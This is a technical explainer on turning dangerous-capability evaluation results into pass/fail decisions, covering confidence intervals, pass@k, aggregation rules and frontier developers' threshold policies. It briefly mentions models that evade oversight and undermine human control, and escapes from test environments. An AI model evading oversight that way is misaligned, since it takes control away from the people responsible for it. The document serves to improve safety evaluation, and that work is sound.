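# Turning uncertain subtask results into pass/fail decisions on dangerous capability thresholds

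## The decision to be made and the two ways it can be wrong

Developers of large AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. In the usual test, called a dangerous-capability evaluation, the model attempts many small tasks several times each. The developer then uses the combined results to decide whether the model has reached a level of ability that the developer's safety policy treats as dangerous. This decision requires statistics because the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. It also requires a judgment about how much risk of error is acceptable, which statistics cannot provide.

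### What a capability threshold is for

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in words in a safety policy, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise to add those safeguards an "if-then commitment". For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will add security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of those policies.

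These thresholds are harder to test than ordinary skills because they concern harm in the world. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. A model that can explain uranium enrichment doesn't provide the centrifuges needed to do it. There are fewer physical obstacles of this kind for a model that can find and exploit software flaws, because entire cyber operations take place online.

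If the evaluators judge the model to be below the threshold, the developer continues work under the safeguards already in place. If they judge it to be at or above the threshold, a typical policy commits the developer to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to limit misuse by customers. Many policies also commit the developer to halt deployment, or even development, if it cannot do both well enough.

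Reaching a threshold doesn't automatically rule out deployment or further training. In the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the developer first asks whether the model has the capability, and then whether added safeguards would make it safe to proceed. Task results help answer the first question, but judging the safeguards requires different tests.

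OpenAI went through this sequence in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its highest cybersecurity threshold. The company tightened its security controls and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The downsides, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), were delays to parts of the model's development and release, restricted access to its most advanced cyber capabilities, and extra checks that can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. On September 3, OpenAI released the model with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).

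The key phrase in the August announcement was "rule out", which means to show, at a stated level of confidence, that the model is below a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold and applied heightened safeguards as a precaution, which is the stricter way to treat an unclear result. Evidence can clearly place a model below the threshold, clearly place it above, or be unclear, but the decision has only two outcomes, so someone has to decide how to classify the unclear cases.

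### Runs, tasks, families and suites

Evaluators cannot reasonably test the harmful act itself. CSIS notes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and argues that evaluators should not try to do so after recent escapes from test environments. A small task in an isolated environment is a workable substitute that evaluators can repeat cheaply and often score with a program. A single task provides little evidence about a broad ability, so they use many.

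A task, or subtask, is one test item. A run is one attempt by the model at a task, and the model usually gets several runs per task. Evaluators commonly score each run 1 for success and 0 for failure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes METR's Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks broadly relevant to software engineering. Each task consists of written instructions, such as "train this classifier", and an automated function that scores the result.

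A task family is a group of tasks that share a skill, setting or author, so a model that succeeds at one is more likely to succeed at the others. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), an earlier METR paper, gives the example of a "crossword" family that includes creating a 3x3 puzzle and creating a 5x5 puzzle. METR drew 97 tasks from 46 families in one of its collections, and gave less weight to families with many tasks so that no single skill would dominate.

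The suite is the whole set of tasks used to judge one capability threshold. Its tasks are only a sample of those the evaluators could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, bases his statistics on this idea and assumes that a test's questions are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population. The skill across that population is what matters, and the score on the particular questions is evidence about it.

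### Pass, false pass and false alarm

A model passes if evaluators judge it to be below the capability threshold. Unlike on a school exam, a high score counts against passing, and a model that solves none of the hacking tasks passes. Careless testing therefore favors a pass, because a broken tool or a confusing prompt lowers the model's score and makes it look safer.

The cut-off is the test score at which the decision changes. It stands in for the capability threshold, and the two are easy to confuse. Although METR singles out xAI and Magic for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks, most policies describe the threshold in words and leave the cut-off to the evaluators. This makes the verdict hard for outsiders to check. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, complain that companies often make verification difficult by relying on internal, proprietary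 tests.

The decision can go wrong in two ways. A false pass means judging a model to be below the threshold when it has reached it, so a dangerous model is released with safeguards meant for a weaker one. A false alarm means judging a model to have reached the threshold when it has not, so the developer delays or restricts it unnecessarily. The two mistakes are seldom equally harmful, and the cut-off ought to reflect that.

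Manufacturers face a similar problem when they decide whether to approve a production process. They approve it when its measured quality reaches a set level, so a high score is good news, whereas a high score on a dangerous capability is bad news. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) points out that the probability of each kind of mistake depends on how good the process really is and on how large the sample was. The same applies to decisions about dangerous capabilities.

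If a model's true success rate is barely above the cut-off, its measured rate will fall below the cut-off about half the time, producing a false pass, however many runs the evaluators make. If the true rate is far above the cut-off, a false pass is rare, and more runs make it rarer. A claim such as "this test has a 5% chance of a false pass" is therefore incomplete without the assumed gap between the model's true rate and the cut-off.

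### Standard error and confidence interval

Language models generate text partly at random, so repeated runs give different results. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for analyzing evaluations, two evaluations of a single model can produce scores further apart than the published scores of two rival models.

Take a single task. A model attempts it ten times and succeeds four times, an observed success rate of 40%. Another ten runs might bring three successes, or six. The standard error measures this kind of chance variation: it is the typical distance between an observed rate and the rate that an endless series of runs would show. For results scored 0 or 1, Miller gives the formula

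SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the observed success rate and n the number of independent results. Here that is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 10) = 0.155, or 15.5 percentage points.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate, here about 30 percentage points each way, from 10% to 70%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the evaluation many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. With 40 successes in 100 runs, the interval still extends from 30% to 50%.

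With ten runs, the formula is only a rough approximation. With no successes, it fails because it gives a standard error of zero, as though ten failures proved that the model could never succeed. It also assumes that the n results are independent, which is a problem for a whole suite. Runs of the same task resemble each other more than runs of different tasks do, and tasks in the same family also resemble each other. The per-task error (the uncertainty about a single task) is easy to calculate, but the decision depends on the suite-level error (the uncertainty about the combined result), which has to account for these similarities.

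### An invented suite

This example uses made-up numbers but a typical layout. A developer has written 40 cyber tasks, in eight families of five, to judge whether a model has crossed one capability threshold. The model attempts each task ten times and succeeds in 168 of the 400 runs, or 42%. The developer has decided that the model passes if its mean success rate is below 50%.

| Family | Successes in 50 runs | Success rate |
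|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.80 |
| B | 33 | 0.66 |
| C | 27 | 0.54 |
| D | 23 | 0.46 |
| E | 18 | 0.36 |
| F | 14 | 0.28 |
| G | 9 | 0.18 |
| H | 4 | 0.08 |
| All | 168 of 400 | 0.42 |

The 40 task means have a standard deviation of 0.35, which measures how much the tasks differ from one another (the standard error measures how far their average may be off). This is large for numbers between 0 and 1, so many of the tasks must be ones the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The eight family rates vary less, with a standard deviation of about 0.24, so there are also easy and hard tasks within the same family.

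Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an observation by Nguyen and Fithian about METR's results. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. When runs agree that often, the tenth run of a task adds much less information than the first.

The model scored 42%, 32 successes short of the 50% cut-off, but a different choice of tasks could have reversed the verdict. If the developer had written a second family like A in place of family H, the same model would have scored 51% and would not have passed. This problem is separate from whether 50% was the right cut-off and whether the testers got the best out of the model. The mean also hides the fact that the model already succeeds more often than it fails in families A, B and C, which might matter to an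 attacker.

### The steps, in order

Getting from the table to a defensible verdict takes seven steps. Their order matters because the error on the combined result depends on how the evaluators combine the subtask results, and they need to know that error to set a sensible cut-off.

1. State what the suite is meant to measure: which ability the tasks stand for, and how a model right at the capability threshold would perform on them. Without this the 50% has no meaning.
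2. Choose how the subtask results combine. The mean is one rule. A developer who thinks an attack needs every skill in the suite, or only one of them, should use another, and the same 168 successes may then lead to a different verdict.
3. Compute the error at the level of the suite, allowing for the likeness of runs within a task and of tasks within a family.
4. When tasks differ as much as they do here, fit a hierarchical model, a statistical model that estimates tasks, families and the overall level together, so that each informs the others.
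5. Where successes are few or absent, as in family H, work out how high the true success rate could still be.
6. Allow for errors that more runs do not remove. One of them is the elicitation gap, the difference between what the test drew out of the model and what skilled effort could draw out.
7. Set the cut-off by weighing the cost of a false pass against that of a false alarm, and only then compare the result with it. The developer should settle this rule before seeing the score, since a 42% already on the table makes a cut-off of 50% look more reasonable than it may be.

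## State what the suite is meant to measure

The hypothetical developer passes any model that scores below 50%, but has not yet said what a model scoring 50% would succeed at half the time, or why half is the right cutoff. The answers have to come from the wording of the capability threshold, but developers' policies leave much unspecified.

### What the policies specify

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, given here as OpenAI restated them in September 2026. The first is that the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them (zero-day exploits) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second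 is that the model, given only a general goal, can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Evaluators have to settle several things before they can score a model against these conditions.

| Wording | What the evaluators have to settle |
|---|---|
| "many" | Whether five systems are enough, or fifty |
| "hardened" | Which defenses the test targets must have, and how up to date they must be |
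| "functional" exploits | Whether crashing the target counts, or only taking control of it |
| "without human intervention" | Whether a person may set up the tools or restart a stalled run |
| "novel" strategies | Who judges whether a strategy is new |

The two conditions also need different tests. The first concerns breadth, which a suite of separate exploit tasks measures fairly well. The second concerns stringing many steps together against one target. An attacker can sometimes do that with stolen passwords and no exploits, so a low score on exploit tasks doesn't rule it out. Since either condition is sufficient, evaluators can pass a model only if they rule out both. OpenAI's announcement that Astra was Critical included benchmark scores and expert findings but no cut-off. The framework's wording may also change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after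 the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains numbers, but none of them is a test score. A model can reach the threshold for automating AI research in two ways. The first is if Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning "within a factor of 5". The second is if Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities overall, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

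In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' gain in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81. This is a much stronger condition than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. An earlier version of the policy could be read either way, and Anthropic removed the ambiguity in April 2026. In July it specified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady but would have been far slower without AI.

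These clarifications change which evidence counts. A survey showing that engineers work twice as fast would have been nearly decisive under one reading of the April ambiguity, but is only indirect evidence under the other. A suite of small tasks cannot measure a company's rate of progress, so task results here can only support an argument that rests mainly on other data.

The words "observe or expect" also leave open what the company is judging. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two Anthropic documents published a day apart in November. In the first, the company said that its newest released model had not met the threshold. In the second, a stock-market filing, it said that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected. Both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other about a trend. A few days before these documents, Cotra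 (2026) had concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the same threshold.

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In place of a fixed test, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, but it concedes that they may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

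Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels". Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and defines each level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so in one of those ways. For cyber attacks, the level is enough "uplift", or help to attackers, to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI.

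That makes uplift the difference between what attackers achieve with and without the model, but the invented suite only measures what the model does alone. If ordinary attackers could already solve the same 42% of tasks, the model might add little. A model that solves almost nothing alone could still greatly help a skilled person who gets stuck on one step. The 168 successes are therefore more direct evidence about OpenAI's first condition, which concerns a model working without people, than about Google's.

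Small differences in wording can also make two similar thresholds require different things. Google's level for automating research requires a model to do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. A system that could do all of this work at four times the human cost would be within Anthropic's cost limit but probably outside Google's.

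### These tasks, or all tasks like them

Once evaluators know which ability they want to measure, they have to choose the quantity that the score estimates. The 42% in the invented suite could estimate benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, or generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses these terms.

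For benchmark accuracy, the 40 tasks are the whole target, and the only source of chance is that runs of the same task can turn out differently. The average of p(1 − p) over the 40 tasks is 0.124, which gives a standard error of

√( 0.124 / (40 × 9) ) = 0.019

where 9 is one less than the number of runs per task, a standard correction for small samples. The 95% interval extends from 38% to 46%, so the whole of it is below the 50% cut-off.

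For generalized accuracy, it also matters which tasks the developer happened to write. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the task means divided by the square root of the number of tasks:

0.35 / √40 = 0.055

The interval now extends from 31% to 53%. The developer can rule out a rate of 50% on these 40 tasks, but not on tasks like them. Even this wider interval is too narrow, because it doesn't account for how similar tasks within a family are.

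NIST found the same pattern in real data. Its researchers tested 22 models on three benchmarks, and its *New Report* compares the intervals for some of those models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they accounted for the selection of questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

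The comparison also shows a problem with a common shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, though evaluators can narrow them with more runs per question or a statistical model. For benchmark accuracy, the intervals are wider than necessary. In a safety decision, overly wide intervals lead to false alarms. Using the narrow benchmark interval for a claim about tasks in general is worse, because it leads to false passes.

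Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when the test items are themselves the threat, such as a list of known flaws in equipment that a power company can't replace. It also suits checking whether a new version of a model does better than the last on the same tasks. Most thresholds are broader. The "many" systems in OpenAI's threshold include some that no evaluator has tested, so generalized accuracy is the right measure there.

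Generalized accuracy extends only to items similar to those in the suite. If the developer wrote 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, the wider interval covers other competition-style tasks but not attacks on a real electricity grid. Calculating the interval also requires assuming that the tasks are roughly a random sample, but people who write tasks tend to choose what is convenient to build and score. Evaluators can reduce this problem by first listing the kinds of target and skill named in the threshold, then writing tasks for each.

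### One attempt or several

The 42% is the success rate per attempt, but attackers often get more than one attempt. Suppose the invented developer's records show that the model solved 33 of the 40 tasks at least once in its ten runs. Its success rate within ten attempts is then 82.5%, almost double the rate per attempt, from the same runs. A 50% cut-off chosen for single attempts can't be reused for the ten-attempt rate, because a model at the capability threshold would also score much higher with ten attempts.

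Which of the two measures is right depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone building an exploit on their own copy of a program can run the model hundreds of times and keep the version that works, which they can identify because it takes control of the program. Success within many attempts suits this threat. It is also the most natural reading of OpenAI's first condition, since an exploit that took ten tries to build still works. During a live break-in, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the success rate per attempt is more relevant. Replacing a research staff requires reliability, so the useful measure might even be the chance that every one of several attempts succeeds.

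Evaluators should choose the number of attempts, k, before testing, because it determines how many runs they need. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimated measures of repeated success over k = 60 attempts from only five trials per task. The plain calculation was off by an average of 13 to 15 percentage points across three datasets. A statistical model that first estimated how success rates varied across tasks reduced the error to between 1 and 7 points. When k was no larger than the number of trials, the plain calculation did better than the model on two of the three datasets.

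A developer who settles on ten attempts per task and runs each task ten times can count the tasks that the model solved. If the developer later decides that a determined attacker would make 60 attempts, the result will depend on assumptions about how the model would have done in the other 50.

### An average, or a level of difficulty

Both rates are averages over tasks, so they depend on the mix of easy and hard ones. Swapping family H for a second family like A, for example, would reverse the invented developer's verdict. Adding hard tasks lowers the rates instead. A developer could turn a dangerous score into a pass by writing more tasks that no current model can solve, even if they only meant to keep the suite challenging.

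Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) offers a measure that is less sensitive to the mix of tasks. Irregular, an AI security company, groups tasks by difficulty and calculates the model's success rate at each level. The rate is typically near 100% on the easiest tasks, falls through a middle range and is near zero on the hardest. The evaluators choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and define the model's capability level as the difficulty at which its success rate falls to that value.

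Suppose families A to H of the invented suite are in order of difficulty, from level 1 to level 8. The model succeeds 18% of the time at level 7 and 8% at level 8, so a straight line between the two points crosses 10% at level 7.8. The curve crosses 50% at level 3.5. If the developer's threat analysis put the danger at level 6, the model would be well past it by the 10% rule and well short of it by the 50% rule. Adding more easy families like A would raise the average but not move either crossing point.

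A 10% rule suits attackers who can tolerate failed attempts, since at that rate one attempt in ten succeeds on average. For an operation with only one chance, a rate of 50% or higher would make more sense. Both rules focus on the hardest tasks the model can do, which is usually where the danger is. An average obscures the results on those tasks by mixing them with results on routine ones.

One of the method's two weaknesses is that, with a low preset rate, the result depends on the few successes at the hard end of the suite. The model succeeded in only 4 of its 50 runs in family H. With 6 successes, its rate there would have been 12%, the curve would never have fallen to 10%, and the developer could have said only that the model's level was above 8.

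It also requires someone to rank the tasks by difficulty, and that ranking may not match how hard the tasks are for a model. In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. If the labels are wrong, the curve may cross the preset rate more than once. METR's time horizon, a related measure, avoids subjective labels by using how long a task takes human experts, but tasks that take people a long time aren't always hard for models.

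To judge whether a model is dangerous, Irregular compares its capability level with a separate analysis of the threat, which lists the combinations of abilities that would make an attack possible and the minimum level of each. Meeting the requirements of any one combination is enough. Irregular's example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks on its own. A model that can only write deceptive emails to chosen targets isn't relevant to that threat, but even a basic ability to exploit flaws and move through a network would greatly change the assessment. The invented suite would therefore need a curve for each of these abilities, with enough tasks at each level to draw it.

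### Cut-offs below the threshold

Even a perfectly measured score describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. Developers keep training their models, and users find better ways to prompt them and connect them to tools. Evaluators therefore often add an early-warning cut-off, set low enough that a model will reach it some time before it becomes dangerous.

Google calls its version an alert threshold. It is meant to signal that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment, and Google can base it on expert opinion as well as test results. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which usually includes stronger safeguards. The safety buffer is the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level. If models improve faster than expected, Google may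 test them more often or adjust the alert threshold.

The size of the buffer should depend on how much scores rise between assessments. Suppose the invented developer's models have been gaining about ten percentage points on the suite per assessment. An alert at 40% would give roughly one assessment's notice before a model reached 50%. The model that scored 42% would pass but set off the alert, and the developer would start preparing safeguards for its successor. A full calculation would make the buffer larger to allow for errors in the score.

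Predicting the gain is the hard part. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer based on a sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines gains in computing power with gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024. It admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on rough predictions and past observations, and considered the risk of doing so minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly. The new policy called for informal estimates of how further training and research would affect performance.

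Like alert thresholds, Google's "tracked capability levels" are lower than its critical levels. But each tracked level covers its own harm and has its own safeguards, whereas an alert threshold mainly prompts a closer look. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains in an April 2026 update that Google added tracked levels to find less extreme risks sooner. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the tracked level is a material risk of attacks whose harm could be significant without being severe.

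A second tracked level concerns models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight. A model reaches it when, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Under this wording, a model has reached the level if the evidence is unclear, so no one needs to decide afterwards how to treat such cases.

An early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives, so crossing it doesn't mean that a disaster is near. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

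### Fixing the cut-off before the results

These choices give the developer a lot of freedom. From the same 400 runs, the invented developer could report a clear pass on these 40 tasks, an unclear result on tasks like them, a success rate of 82.5% within ten attempts, or a capability level of 7.8. A developer who sees all four results before choosing, with a release date approaching, will find it easy to believe that the most convenient one is the right one to report.

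Choosing the method of analysis after seeing the results can greatly increase the error rate. If three independent methods each have a 50% chance of passing a model that is just above the capability threshold, the probability that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. Analyses of the same runs tend to agree, so the real probability would be lower, but it can't be less than the 50% for a single method.

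Google's framework has a milder form of this problem. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, its response plan may include updating the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the threshold was set too low, since people learn to ignore constant false alarms. But an alert threshold that is raised each time a model reaches it gives no warning, and the people who decide to raise it already know the model's score.

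Anthropic made a serious argument against fixing everything in advance when it stopped using prespecified evaluations in 2024. It argued that predefined tests can miss emerging risks, or can be too cautious compared with the actual threshold of concern. Its most accurate tests were also changing so often that getting board approval beforehand was impractical. We would indeed learn little about the models of 2026 from a suite written in 2024. But flexibility makes the verdict depend more on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of its research threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

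Much of this objection is about fixing the tests too early, but a developer can change the tests without choosing the cut-off after seeing the results. Whenever the suite changes, the developer can set a new cut-off before running the model on the new tests. One way is to have people with the skill level the policy describes attempt the same tasks, and use their success rate to estimate how a model at the threshold would score. If new evidence turns up during testing, the developer can be more cautious immediately, but wait to relax the cut-off until the next round or until someone outside the company approves.

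For the invented suite, a short, dated statement would be enough. The developer would define the target as the model's mean success rate per attempt on tasks of the kind the eight families represent. It would set the cut-off at 50%, because people with the skill described in the policy solved about half of the tasks, and the alert at 40%. The date would let an outsider check that the developer chose the 50% cut-off before anyone had seen the 42% result.

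## Choose how subtask results combine

In its dated statement, the invented developer commits to using a mean success rate. Averaging is one of four common ways to combine task results, and the right choice depends on how an attacker would use the skills the tasks measure. The table applies each rule to the same 400 runs. In the last two rows, each of the eight families stands for one step of an attack or one route to harm.

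| Rule | Result for the invented suite | Threat it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 42% | Many separate targets, where each success adds to the harm |
| Count of tasks solved | 33 of 40 | An attacker who can retry in private and recognize a success |
| Every step is needed | 0.02% if the steps are independent, 8% at most | One operation with eight mandatory steps |
| Any one route is enough | 80% at least | Eight skills, each dangerous alone |

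A developer that changes the rule also has to choose a new cut-off. For an eight-step attack, 50% would be far too lenient, because a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would complete only 43% of its attacks if the steps were independent.

### The average

The average is the sum of the tasks' success rates divided by the number of tasks:

average = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Averaging fits a threat whose harm adds up across many separate targets. If criminals used the model once against each of 1,000 small companies whose defenses resembled the 40 tasks, a mean success rate of 42% would predict about 420 break-ins. The hypothetical developer is worried about such attacks, so it keeps the average.

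An average can mislead because strong results make up for weak ones. A model that succeeds 60% of the time in seven families and never in the eighth has a mean of 52.5%, so it doesn't pass. But if a real attack needs all eight skills, this model cannot complete one, and the verdict is a false alarm. Another model that succeeds every time in one family and 20% of the time in the other seven has a mean of 30%. It passes easily, even if the family it has mastered, such as attacks on power stations, is the one that matters.

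Doubling the dangerous family's weight raises the second model's mean to only 38%. The family would need more than four times the weight of each other family to bring the mean to 50%.

Clinical trials have this problem when they use a "composite endpoint", which merges several outcomes into one. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes a kidney trial whose main result was the first occurrence of any of three events: a doubling of creatinine in the blood (a sign of failing kidneys), end-stage kidney disease, or death. Doublings of creatinine made up 52% of these first events and deaths 29%. The FDA warns that such a composite can look favorable even when the treatment makes a more important component worse, and it wants trial reports to include the results for each component. Evaluators can likewise publish the family rates next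 to the mean.

A gate, which lets one result override the average, is a stronger remedy. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday work by AI agents, averages each agent's scores for completing a task and recovering from errors, then multiplies the result by a safety score. Any forbidden action sets the safety score, and therefore the total, to zero. A capability suite could use a gate in the other direction, refusing a pass whenever the score for a family of subtasks that is dangerous on its own reaches that family's limit, whatever the mean across families.

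### The count of tasks solved

Under the count rule, a task is solved if the model succeeds in at least one of its k runs, and the result is the number of tasks solved. For a task with success rate p, the chance of at least one success in k independent runs has its own name, pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Counting a task as solved if any of ten runs succeeds is appropriate when attackers can retry in private, but it can also make a weak model look strong. A task with a 5% success rate per run has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of being counted as solved. On a suite of 40 such tasks, the model would succeed in about 5% of runs but be credited with solving about 16 tasks. A second evaluation would also find about 16 solved tasks, but only about six would be the same as in the first.

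OpenAI counts successes on its cyber range, a set of simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model with a 5% chance of success per trial would pass 56% of the time, and two equally able models at that level would get different results almost half the time. This makes changes between models hard to interpret. The system card (the test report published with a model) for GPT-5.2-Codex reports that it failed two scenarios that the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved. GPT-5.3-Codex then solved both. The pass/fail results don't show whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded in one trial or all 16, so readers can't tell whether the later failures reflect a lost skill or bad luck.

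Evaluators can require more than one success before counting a task as solved. If they require at least three successes in ten runs, a task with a 5% success rate counts as solved about 1% of the time, while one with a 50% rate still counts about 95% of the time. But an attacker who can make 100 private attempts will almost certainly succeed at the 5% task at least once, so requiring only one success is more accurate for that threat.

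When evaluators make more runs than the k they want to report, they can use all of them. With c successes in n runs, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. OpenAI makes 16 runs of each hacking-competition challenge and reports pass@12. By this formula, a challenge that the model solved once in 16 runs scores 12/16, or 75%. Choosing the 12 best runs would score it 100%. OpenAI describes the measure as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which could mean either.

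The matching measure for threats that depend on reliability is pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, or pᵏ. A small loss of skill can lower pass^k much more than pass@k. If a model's success rate falls from 90% to 80%, its pass@3 drops only from 99.9% to 99.2%, but its pass^3 drops from 73% to 51%. When Ye and colleagues injected errors, such as timeouts, into the agents' tools, pass@3 stayed fairly stable, while pass^3 fell by as much as 24 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3, so the choice of measure also changed which model ranked first.

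### Every step is needed

An attack that needs several steps succeeds only if all of them do. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing it is the product of their success rates:

P(all) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For five steps at 0.9 each, this gives 0.9⁵ = 0.59. But steps of the same attack are rarely independent. A model that correctly identifies the target's software in step one will probably find the later steps easier too. When nothing is known about the dependence, the single-step rates only limit the answer to a range, given by the Fréchet bounds:

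max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

If five steps each succeed with probability 0.9, the whole attack succeeds with probability between 0.5 and 0.9. Each step fails in 10% of attacks. If no two steps ever fail in the same attack, 50% of attacks fail. If all five steps always fail together, only 10% of attacks fail.

The range matters more when the steps are hard. For the eight families of the invented suite, multiplication gives about 0.02%, or one attack in 5,000, but the upper bound is 8%, the rate for the weakest family. A developer that wants to avoid a false pass should use the upper bound unless it has evidence about how the steps depend on each other. Running the model on the whole attack is the most direct way to get that evidence.

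Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can badly underestimate risk when the steps share a hidden cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a campaign in which every attempt succeeds if a hidden condition holds and fails if it doesn't. If the condition holds with probability r, the chance of completing two steps is r, but multiplication gives r². When r is 10%, the true risk is 10%, ten times the estimate of 1%. To justify multiplying, evaluators have to assume that the model's chance of completing the next step never exceeds the rate measured in testing, whatever happened earlier in the attack. Testing the steps separately doesn't check that assumption.

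Attackers can also retry, so the developer needs to know how much progress an attacker loses after a failure. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the model can make 100 attempts in total, each at a single step with an independent 10% chance of success. If every failure sends it back to the first step, perhaps because the defenders lock it out, its chance of finishing the attack is below 1%. If it keeps its completed steps, it needs only four successes in 100 attempts, and its chance is over 99%.

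The same issue affects how many attempts a set of test results can cover. In an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues (2024), two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of the four steps of a task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used those 40 failures to calculate how many attempts at single steps a model could make with the risk of completing the task still below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They found that it could make at least 169 if a failure erases all progress, but only 10 if it erases none.

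Another weakness of the every-step rule is that the model may not need to supply every step. CSIS points out that attackers may already have some of the resources they need. A criminal group may have stolen passwords, and a laboratory may have trained staff, so the one step that a model can't do may be one that its user doesn't need help with. CSIS also cites evidence from biology that results for a single step can differ from results for the whole process. Nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found that AI had no significant effect on completing a multistage process. The laboratory result is more relevant to a novice, but the protocol result may be more relevant to a trained virologist who lacks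 only the protocol.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a finding by Højmark and colleagues (2024) that estimates built from separate steps can also understate success on the whole task. Evaluators start the model from prepared positions, which may differ from the ones it would reach by itself, and a capable model may find a route that skips a step.

### Any one route is enough

Sometimes one skill is enough for serious harm. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

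P(any) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

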